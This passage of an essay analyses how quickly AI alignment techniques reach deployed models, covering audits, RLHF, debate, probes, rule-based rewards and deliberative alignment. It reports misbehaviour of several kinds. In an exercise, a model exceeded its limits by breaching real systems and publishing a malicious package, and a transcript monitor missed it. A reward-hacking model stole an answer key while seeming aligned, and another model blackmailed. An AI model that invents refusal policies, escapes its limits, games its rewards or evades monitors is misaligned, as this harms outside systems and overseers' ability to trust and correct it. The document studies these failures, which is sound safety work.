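The method often removes misbehaviour under ordinary conditions and tends to reduce it even when a trigger is present. They therefore consider it useful to developers who know that a clean result on standard tests can be misleading, and do not advise companies to stop using it.

### The audit that missed Mythos 5

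Audits are the shallowest technique in terms of where they act, because they don't change the model. They are also quick to adopt, and Anthropic has published an assessment with its new models since Claude 4. Much of the evidence that other techniques work comes from these audits, so a flaw in them would weaken the evidence for all the others.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had filters against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of most earlier Claude models, though it noted occasional reckless actions. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low.

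Seven weeks later, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open. Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used passwords that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It kept reasoning that all this was a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

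The audits before release had given no warning of this. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since built one in a simulated internet and run each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Opus 4.8 in 39%. Both rates are probably too high, because the program running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was simulated. The difference between the models is more informative, and the June audit had rated them about the same.

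That mistake affected the model that customers received. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of some exercises that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse in the audit, but within the normal variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers resumed training from a mid-training checkpoint with more exercises of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

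In this case a deeper technique was ready, but a shallow one, the audit, gave the company too little reason to keep it. Audits also need to catch models that behave badly only in certain settings, and that may get harder. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's exercises that allow cheating. The model attacked outside systems in simulations to steal an answer key, yet it seemed aligned in tests with no clear grader to please. One of the researchers commented that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that this model is misaligned.

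A filter outside the model can be shallow and still stop harm that the model's own training did not prevent. The hacking exercises ran without filters, as is normal for such tests, but Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Another outside safeguard, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reviewer also accepted the reasoning about a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

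Repairing the training itself has taken longer. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By spring 2026 it was producing new exercises faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the exercises for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults. Some flawed ones still got through afterwards, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings. Reward hacking therefore supports the objection better than blackmail does, because the fix was still incomplete more than a year after Anthropic began working on it, even though inoculation prompting had been in use since May 2025.

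### RLHF at the same age

Techniques should be compared at the same age, and RLHF's early deployments also looked shallow. Neither the API beta of January 2021 nor the default models of a year later used reinforcement learning, so dating RLHF from either means accepting a shallower deployment than most of the recent ones. At its general release in November 2022, RLHF covered two models from one company.

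RLHF did act deep inside the model, but its effect outside the tests was mixed from the start. It had not made InstructGPT significantly less biased, and universal jailbreaks were circulating by 2023. Kutasov and colleagues found that RLHF on chats, which had been enough for chatbots, was not enough for Claude 4, released 30 months after ChatGPT, when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment with the same pattern. After RLHF safety training, a model that had learned to cheat behaved perfectly in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of its misalignment remained in some agentic tests. RLHF therefore also had the old problem of good behaviour not extending beyond the training data.

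RLHF did spread quickly after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's Claude, released four months later, used most of the same process, and by April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT, Meta had also used RLHF in Llama 3. The table below scores the main cases on the four questions. The scores are judgements based on published evidence, and companies may be doing more than they disclose.

| Technique and age when scored | Acts inside the model? | Covers many models? | Holds outside the tests? | Kept by later models? |
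|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, at release | Yes | No, two | Partly | Too early |
| RLHF, 17 months | Yes | Yes, at least three companies | Partly | Yes |
| Constitutional AI, 32 months | Yes | Partly, one company | Partly | Yes |
| Instruction hierarchy, at release | Yes | No, one small model | Partly | Too early |
| Constitutional classifiers, 13 months | No | Partly, one company | Partly | Yes |
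| Inoculation prompting, 6 months | Partly, some coding exercises | Partly, one company | Unclear | Yes |
| Test-like scenarios against blackmail, 8 months | Yes | No, two | No | No |
| Training on reasons for good conduct, 8 months | Yes | Partly, one company | Partly | Yes |

The clearest difference is coverage. At 17 months, at least three companies were using RLHF, while at 13 months all published deployments of constitutional classifiers were still Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues only hoped that other companies could apply similar methods. The objection is right in that sense, because a technique that reaches one company's models in four months has not reached the industry. It is also right about the first blackmail fix, which fails three of the four questions.

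But the objection does not explain the fall in lags. Even if constitutional classifiers and inoculation prompting are excluded as too shallow, the remaining rows in the table have lags of three months or less. Constitutional AI is the strongest counterexample. It changed the training signal for harmlessness throughout the model, and Anthropic still listed its second stage almost three years later, yet it reached the public three months after its paper. Anthropic could deploy such a deep change quickly because the method replaced one part of a training process that the company already knew how to run.

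## The objection that the easy techniques were adopted first

The other techniques that companies adopted quickly may have been as easy to fit into existing training as Constitutional AI was. If companies adopt the easiest techniques first, this selection by difficulty means that the short lags are real but are a poor guide to how long the remaining techniques will take. A separate problem is truncation, since some techniques may be missing from the table of lags only because companies have not adopted them yet. Leaving out these slow adoptions of recent papers would make lags seem to shrink even if all techniques were equally hard to adopt.

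### How truncation shortens an average

Suppose that a technique takes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 years to get from its paper to a frontier model, with an equal chance of each, and that this never changes. Six papers come out at the end of every year, one for each lag. Someone who collects the data at the end of 2026 will find this:

| Papers from the end of | In use by the end of 2026 | Average lag of those in use | In use within 24 months |
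|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 of 6 | 3.5 years | 2 of 6 |
| 2022 | 4 of 6 | 2.5 years | 2 of 6 |
| 2024 | 2 of 6 | 1.5 years | 2 of 6 |

Of the 2024 techniques, only those that took one or two years have had time to reach deployment, so the average lag is 1.5 years. The four slower ones have not been deployed yet, so the average excludes them. Adoption seems to have become more than twice as fast since 2020, although the actual lags have not changed.

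The last column avoids the problem because every group of papers gets the same 24 months, and a technique not adopted by then counts as a miss. The share adopted in time stays at one third. If companies had halved every lag for the 2024 papers, it would have risen to two thirds. Papers from 2025 have to be left out, even those already adopted, because counting only the quick adoptions would bring the bias back.

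### A rough count

A proper count would start from a list of techniques that someone compiled before knowing which would be adopted. It would also need a rule for variants, an adoption date for each technique and a full 24 months since each paper. The 80 company papers that Delaney, Guest and Williams listed come close, since 24 months had passed for all of them by July 2026. But many of those papers study or test models without proposing a technique, and the list starts in 2022, so it has no earlier papers for comparison.

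Another candidate is *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (December 2020), but its entries are whole plans. The debate plan, for example, adds cross-examination and tools for inspecting a network's internals. A company could use half of such a plan and still be counted as not having adopted it.

A rough count has to make do with well-known techniques whose 24 months are over:

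| Idea paper | Technique | In a general release within 24 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Probes on a model's internal activations | No, about nine years |
| June 2017 | RLHF | No, 65 months |
| May 2018 | Debate | No, still research |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Yes |
| May 2023 | DPO | Yes |
| April 2024 | Instruction hierarchy | Yes |
| By July 2024 | AI control | No, internal use only |
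| By August 2024 | Sparse autoencoders | No |

The share rises from zero of three to three of five. These counts exclude constitutional classifiers, inoculation prompting and training on reasons for good conduct because their papers are too recent.

This is weak evidence of a real change. If the date of the paper made no difference, the three quick adoptions would all fall among the later five about 18% of the time. The three early techniques also had no chance of being adopted within 24 months, because that period had ended for all of them by the time OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale in June 2020, though for debate it had ended only a month earlier. People also remember techniques that companies adopted better than those that went nowhere, so a list of well-known techniques probably overstates the share of recent techniques that were adopted. Still, truncation can't be the whole explanation, since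 three techniques reached customers within a year of their papers.

### The same bias in the history of technology

Economists who study how inventions spread have to deal with truncation too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010). On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later.

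They estimated each country's adoption lag from the shape of its usage curve rather than looking up adoption dates. In their model, use of a technology grows quickly at first and then settles into a steady trend, so a country whose curve is still flattening out must have started recently. The method requires a curve, and they kept only cases with more than ten yearly observations. The internet dates from 1983 in this literature and the data ended in 2003, so a country had to adopt it within about ten years to be in the sample. For railways, which date from 1825, the limit was nearly 170 years.

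Comin and Hobijn describe no correction for this limit, but they acknowledge a related bias. Poor countries often lack usable data on older technologies, which spread slowly, so the average lags for those countries are probably too short. In the worked example above, the average falls by five years per decade with no real change, about the size of the trend they found.

Truncation is still unlikely to explain all of that trend, because lags also fell among inventions whose slow adopters had more than a century to appear. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, a later study of 25 technologies, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated an average lag of 73 years for passenger railways and 36 for cars, which date from 1885. But they chose technologies with good data in both rich and poor countries and assumed that these were representative of everything invented in the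 period. Their sample therefore omits inventions that hardly anyone took up, just as the table of lags omits failed alignment techniques. They also found that as the gap in lags between rich and poor countries narrowed, the gap in how much they used each technology widened.

One remedy for truncation is to wait for more data. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and six more technologies. Three of the inventions in their data date from 1973. Personal computers and mobile phones each took 14 years on average, as Comin and Mestieri had also found. The third, the electric car, took 37 years, and its data begin only in 2010. Including it raises the simple average for 1973 from 14 years to about 22. The average lag for alignment papers from 2023 and 2024 may also rise once the slower techniques are deployed.

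Fink and colleagues still find that lags have fallen. But the only inventions after 1990 in their sample are three generations of mobile network, and they advise caution about the results for these networks in rich countries because there are so few observations.

Another remedy is to keep the non-adopters in the data, as Rose and Joskow did for electric utilities in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*. They used a hazard rate, which is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so in the next period. In the worked example, this rate is one in six in the first year and one in five in the second, whichever year the papers come from, so it correctly shows no change. Rose and Joskow also separated a firm's opportunities to adopt from its willingness to take them, and found that ignoring this difference could make the effect of a firm's size look twice as large as it was. AI companies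 now release models every few months, so they have many more opportunities to adopt a technique than OpenAI had in 2021, and a short lag is not by itself evidence that they have become more willing.

### Pressure against inconvenience

4G phones and electric cars differ in how easy they were to adopt, as well as in their dates. Operators could add 4G to networks they already ran, while electric cars needed chargers, batteries and new factories. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also considers ease of adoption in its model of how AI companies choose alignment techniques. In this model, a company uses a sufficiently reliable technique if the pressure to do so is greater than the inconvenience.

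Pressure can come from the company's leaders or its employees. Inconvenience takes several forms even when a technique works as well as the alternatives:

- It may need different software. An extreme case would be a method that requires training code in Haskell, a language that prevents many bugs but has few of the machine learning tools that exist for Python.
- It may make training more complicated, with more parts that can fail.
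- It may need skills the company lacks. Machine learning researchers tend to find working with human labellers annoying, for example, and so make too little use of methods that depend on them.
- It may need independent red teams, people who attack a system to find its faults, and managers who take their concerns seriously.

On this model, a company can fail to use a good technique because it feels almost no pressure to, or because it cares somewhat but finds the technique too much trouble. If the technique makes the product worse, even strong pressure may not be enough. A lot of the value of applied alignment research comes from making techniques easier to use.

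Most of the quickly adopted techniques were easy to adopt. Constitutional AI and DPO each removed a laborious part of RLHF, while the instruction hierarchy and inoculation prompting mainly changed the training data. RLHF was adopted more slowly, and it required a whole new training process. Redwood's model therefore fits the table of lags well, which supports the objection.

The 24-month share does not solve this problem. If easy techniques always take six months and hard ones always take six years, the share is 40% when four of every ten papers propose easy techniques. If researchers turn to more practical work and seven of every ten papers propose easy techniques, the share rises to 70%, although no technique is adopted any faster than before. Showing that adoption has sped up requires comparing techniques that are about equally hard, and the hard ones of recent years include several that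 no company has deployed.

### Debate

The best-known of these is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their version, two copies of a model take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one copy wins only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to follow a dispute about one small point at a time, without having to work out the answer.

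The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence that is quick to verify, like a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. It includes problems like working out who wins a complicated board game if both sides play perfectly.

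Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This task was very different from judging arguments in ordinary language, and the team left human experiments to future work.

Much of the later research fixed problems in the theory. The original proof assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, a number that multiplies with each small increase in the problem's size. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

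Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy problem into many hard pieces, one of them wrong, and its opponent can't tell which. Shah and Farquhar describe their team's partial solution, prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each piece. The dishonest debater then has to point out which estimate is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

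Even if the theory is right, a company would need evidence that debate works on its own model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) describes how a company could argue that an AI doing research inside it will not sabotage the work. The argument needs four claims: that the AI has become good at the debate game, that this skill means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Buhl lists open research problems that make this argument hard to complete.

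In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their amplified oversight effort was going into debate experiments, which they had not yet published. In October, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) presented debate speeches with the same evidence and conclusion but different styles of reasoning. If the style of reasoning can sway the judge, winning a debate is weaker evidence that the debater is honest.

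By December 2026, debate had gone 103 months without being deployed. If a company deployed it now, its lag would be longer than RLHF's, but the table of lags omits it. Although debate would be inconvenient because training would need two debaters and a judge for every question, this is probably not the main obstacle. Christiano's estimate of the model size at which debate would become interesting was off by a factor of 100, and researchers are still working out when the method can be trusted. Redwood's model starts from techniques that work, and nobody has yet shown that debate works on the problems it was meant for.

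### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Sparse autoencoders and probes both read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally for each token. No single number in such a list stands for one idea, so people can't read the lists directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list x as a sum of a few standard patterns:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

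The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on. Training keeps nearly all of the weights a at zero, and b is a constant. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept that a person could recognise, such as deception, so that they could see what a model was representing at any moment.

Sparse autoencoders were the main focus of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in August 2024. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company reported testing whether the autoencoders were useful in practice. The task was to detect prompts with harmful intent, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the detector's training data. The researchers had 4,046 training examples and another 3,850 that differed in kind from the training data.

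The comparison method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field, which computes a single score as a fixed weighted sum of the activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single dictionary pattern could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 patterns could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction loses information the detector needs.

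The autoencoders did help find flaws in the dataset, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results in such checks with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues decided to give the research lower priority but keep using the autoencoders to explore strange behaviour.

Some researchers disputed that conclusion. Sam Marks, whose own work uses sparse autoencoders, argued that even a perfect one might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the result is better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about sparse autoencoders. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the decision also rested on failures at other tasks, known defects in the autoencoders and the difficulty of finding convincing uses. Later evidence has also been unfavorable.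 In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

The company tried the technique on a practical problem and largely dropped it, so it would be misleading to call this a slow adoption. A quick rejection is as useful to safety as a quick adoption, but it doesn't appear in a count of lags.

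The comparison method did reach customers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. For a prompt of n tokens, the basic version calculates

p = σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

Here xⱼ holds the activations at token j, w holds the learned weights, and w·xⱼ is the token's score. The constant is b, and σ turns the average score into a probability p. If p passes a threshold, the system intervenes. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the main model, which has already computed the activations, whereas having an equally capable model read every conversation could double that cost.

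The team wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary requests from people defending their systems. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and the formula shows why averaging is a problem. As an illustration, suppose that ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and b is zero. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and p is 88%. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with the same harmful passage, the average is −0.94 and p is 28%. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team changed the probe instead. One version averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 5 in this example and gives a p of 99%.

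The best probes were about as accurate as having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts that the probe classified with low confidence produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the study covered only users' prompts, not the model's outputs.

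By January 2026, Google had put probes into public versions of Gemini, about nine years after Alain and Bengio's paper. This is the longest completed lag here. But they introduced probes to study what networks learn, when there were no commercial chatbots that needed protection. Measured from Smith and colleagues' finding that probes could detect harmful intent, the lag is at most about a year. Much of that year was probably spent on problems that had not come up in the first test, such as long prompts.

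### Tasks without clear answers

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" without making much progress. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging which of two research ideas is more promising, don't have checkable answers as maths problems do, and hard ones may be beyond the people supervising them. The team wanted methods for training models on such work even when nobody can reliably grade the results. Leike's best guess at the reason for the slow progress is that the fuzzy tasks that have labels don't benefit from careful reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning don't help.

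He thinks researchers may be able to work around the problem. Models with poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying could try many of them and repeat the most interesting results. A commenter replied that fuzzy judgement is part of every step of research, from structuring the code to deciding which patterns to report, so there is no separate step to check. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes.

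This case has no lag to measure, because there is not yet a technique to adopt, but it still supports the objection. Leike describes present alignment work as "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Most of the quickly adopted techniques depend on developers being able to read the training examples and tell whether an answer is harmful or whether the model blackmailed somebody.

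### Whether any quick adoption was hard

The usual reply to the objection is that some recent quick adoptions were not trivial. Constitutional AI is a poor example because it saved the company work, so adopting it was not inconvenient even though it changed the model deeply. The fix for agentic misalignment is also a poor example, since Leike himself cites it as evidence that "simple interventions" are very effective.

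Constitutional classifiers are a stronger example. Anthropic had to train two extra models and pay to run them on live conversations. A company that cared only about convenience would not have done this, yet the classifiers reached customers in four months. Probes were also hard to adopt. Shah and Farquhar call them "quite a complex change in production" because they touch many parts of Google's systems.

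Both cases fit Redwood's model if the pressure was high, and there are signs that it was. Anthropic deployed the classifiers as part of a safety standard that it had written in advance. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a similar document, with starting work on safeguards well before the company needed them, and mention probes as a case where this helped. Such written commitments may be a real cause of shorter lags. They would help most with safeguards against misuse, such as these two techniques.

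RLHF is the natural comparison because it was also inconvenient. It reached the public 29 months after OpenAI began selling a capable model, while the classifiers took four months and probes took about a year. Adoption therefore seems to have become faster for techniques that are troublesome to install but known to work, although the evidence is three cases and both recent ones act outside the model's training. No similar comparison is possible for techniques that researchers still have to get working. Debate has already taken longer than RLHF, and faster releases or larger safety teams will not bring it to customers until someone shows that its winners are usually honest.

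## The objection that publication dates explain the shorter lags

Probes took about nine years to reach Gemini, but the lag is about zero if counted from the paper Google's researchers published on them in January 2026. Several of the short lags at other companies may have a similar explanation. If a company trains a model with its own method before publishing it, the lag is zero or negative, however long the research took.

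A subtraction gives the size of the effect:

measured lag = time from working method to deployment − time from working method to paper

Suppose a team gets a method working in January and releases a model trained with it in June, so the method took five months to reach customers. The measured lag from paper to release is five months if the team publishes in January, zero if it publishes in June, and minus six months if it publishes in December.

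If companies had always waited equally long to publish, every measured lag would be too short by the same amount, and the fall since RLHF would still be real. Publication dates can explain the fall only if companies now wait longer to publish, or if the RLHF lag is measured from a different kind of paper than the recent lags are.

### Rule-based rewards

RLHF for safety depends on what labellers think a safe answer looks like. Mu and her co-workers at OpenAI describe an experiment in which some labellers, ranking answers about self-harm, preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Labels also go out of date whenever the company changes its safety policy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced most of this labelling with a language model that checks answers against written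 rules:

1. Researchers decide what a good response to each kind of request looks like. A request for help with a violent crime should get a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm should get a more sympathetic refusal. Harmless requests should get an answer.
2. They break these descriptions into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.
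3. A grader, which is a language model that does not change during training, reads an answer and gives the probability that each statement is true.
4. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, one that has learned only what people find helpful.
5. To set the weights, a model writes several answers to one prompt whose correct ranking the researchers already know, for example a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults and a harmful answer. The researchers adjust the weights until the formula ranks them correctly.

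Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on the total:

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + …

Here p is the prompt, c is the answer, most of the φs are probabilities from the grader, and each w is the weight on its φ. For example, a request for bomb instructions might have weights of +1 for an apology, −2 for criticising the user and −4 for complying. The helpfulness model gives a full answer 3 points, but the grader assigns a 95% probability that it complies, so the total is 3 − 3.8 = −0.8. A polite refusal gets 0.5 for helpfulness plus 0.9 for a probable apology, which makes 1.4. If the grader also assigns a 90% probability that the refusal criticises the user, the total drops to −0.4.

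Mu and colleagues measured how often a model handled unsafe prompts safely (S) and how often it complied with safe ones (U), and combined the two as F1 = 2SU / (S + U). A model that refuses everything has a U of zero and so scores zero. Models trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for models trained on human safety labels. Models with no safety training scored 95.8, higher than those trained on human labels, because training on the labels had made models refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions, but the grader had to be large. The smallest one they tried was right about 44% of the time and the largest about 94%.

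OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, published in July 2024, reports that the company had been using the method since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, including in GPT-4o mini. The lag is therefore minus 16 months, the most negative in the series.

That figure leaves out OpenAI's earlier *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which appeared with the model and already outlined the method. GPT-4 read each answer together with a set of rules and sorted it into one of four classes: a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The class determined an extra reward during RLHF. Anyone could have built a version from this description, so the lag should be measured from the GPT-4 report, which makes it zero. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that reduction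 came from all its safety work, including extra training data, so the rules' share of it is unknown.

The idea of scoring answers against specific rules was older still. DeepMind had used it in Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, for which people annotated more than 14,000 conversations. The lag to GPT-4 is six months if counted from Sparrow and three if counted from the Constitutional AI paper, which Mu and colleagues name as the most prominent earlier use of AI feedback. OpenAI probably did not get the idea from Anthropic in that time, since it released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. More likely, both companies were working on AI feedback in parallel. If so, the lag between one company's paper and the other's product is a coincidence of timing and is not evidence of adoption.

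### Deliberative alignment

Both RLHF and rule-based rewards leave the model to work out the safety policy from the answers that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), dated 20 December, introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the policy. It is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it for its first family of these, the o-series, in four steps:

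1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system message and has the model respond to a prompt. The chain of thought then cites the policy and discusses how it applies. A second model that can also read the policy filters out the poor responses.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the system message and trains the model on the remaining prompts, chains of thought and answers. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now has to know what the policy says.
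4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, with the second model supplying the reward.

People write the policies but do not label any answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1 in a simple letter-substitution code how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website, and tells it not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, reviews the policy on illegal behaviour and refuses.

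OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found it better both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts. Fifteen days before the paper, in the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) had published figures for its own models:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set of harmful requests, safe responses | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with real users, safe responses | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
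| Harmless prompts that sound harmful, answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |

GPT-4o did not reason before answering, so the table cannot separate the effect of deliberative alignment from the effect of reasoning in general. The system card also reports a side effect that other safety training would be unlikely to have. OpenAI ran a monitor over 102,443 responses from o1-preview and flagged 180 as deceptive. In 91 of those, the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example, a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, and the model refused after concluding in its reasoning that this would be academic cheating.

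According to the system card, the o1 models could reason about OpenAI's safety policies, so the method was in use when o1 came out on 5 December. The lag is zero in calendar months, or minus three if o1-preview, on sale since September, counts as the first release. OpenAI wrote that it had aligned the o-series with this method, and o1-preview's scores and the policies it invented suggest that this included the preview.

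A sceptic can say that much of this method is Constitutional AI with a new name. Both methods start from written rules, which a model uses to generate training data and to judge answers. From the Constitutional AI paper of December 2022, the lag is 21 months to o1-preview and 24 months to o1. Steps 2 and 3 are also a form of context distillation, which OpenAI had already borrowed for the instruction hierarchy. Measured from the 2021 paper on context distillation, the lag to o1 is three years.

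OpenAI replies that its method differs in kind, because in Constitutional AI the rules only produce labels, and the model that learns from the labels never reads the rules. The blogger thezvi also noted similarities and differences between the two methods in *On Deliberative Alignment*. OpenAI has a point, which is easiest to see in Anthropic's first stage, where Anthropic trained the model only on the rewritten answers and discarded the criticism that led to them. Deliberative alignment keeps the equivalent of the criticism and trains on that too. Deliberative alignment also needs a model that thinks before it answers, and OpenAI did not sell one until September 2024.

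Neither date gives a good adoption lag. The figure of minus three months reflects when OpenAI wrote its paper. The 24 months include time spent inventing a substantially better version of Constitutional AI, not just adopting it. Anthropic had got the original version to customers in three months. The relevant interval runs from the day OpenAI's researchers first got deliberative alignment working to the day o1-preview went on sale, but OpenAI has not published the first date.

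### A negative lag with a known start

Anthropic has published an approximate start date for its training on reasons for good conduct, which it used from November 2025 and described in May 2026. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the work began after Anthropic found the blackmail problem in Claude 4, released in May 2025. Going from the start of research to deployment therefore took about six months, or slightly longer if the work started before the release.

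That duration would be the same if Anthropic had published in December 2025 or never. The negative lag understates how long the work took here, but the work was in fact quick. However, part of the method was not new, because training on synthetic documents resembled what Anthropic had done in an earlier study of how to audit models.

The delay in publishing had a cost for other companies, which had to wait six months after Opus 4.5 to read about the techniques.

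### What companies hold back

The best evidence that a company has become slower to publish concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on releasing research to protect its competitive position. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that story, mentions a six-month embargo and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The story drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

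An embargo of this kind takes six months off the measured lag of every paper it covers, and the approvals may take off more. It is unclear whether any alignment papers count as strategic. The alignment team has kept publishing, and its July 2026 summary lists papers on chain-of-thought monitoring, auditing and probes. But most of the mitigation work by Shah and Farquhar's team is unpublished, and unpublished techniques cannot appear in a table of lags because they have no publication date to measure from. Their absence could make the measured lags look too short or too long, depending on how quickly Google adopted them.

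OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have announced any rule in 2026 on when their own staff may publish. The closest is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* from November 2026, which describes how four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will examine OpenAI's models from the inside. Its protocols cover publication and disclosure periods for those assessments, but not for OpenAI's own papers.

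At the two companies, the delay between release and paper was about one month for InstructGPT, 16 months for rule-based rewards, three for deliberative alignment and six for Anthropic's 2025 safety training. The delays did not increase steadily, although four cases are too few to reveal a small increase.

The lag fell from 65 months for RLHF to three for Constitutional AI, and publication delays are too short to explain that drop. The longest delay here is 16 months, and DeepMind's reported embargo is six. Delays of that size can easily turn a lag of three months into minus three. A more serious problem for the comparison is that RLHF's lag is measured from an idea paper, while several of the later ones are measured from deployment papers.

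### Slow academic publishing

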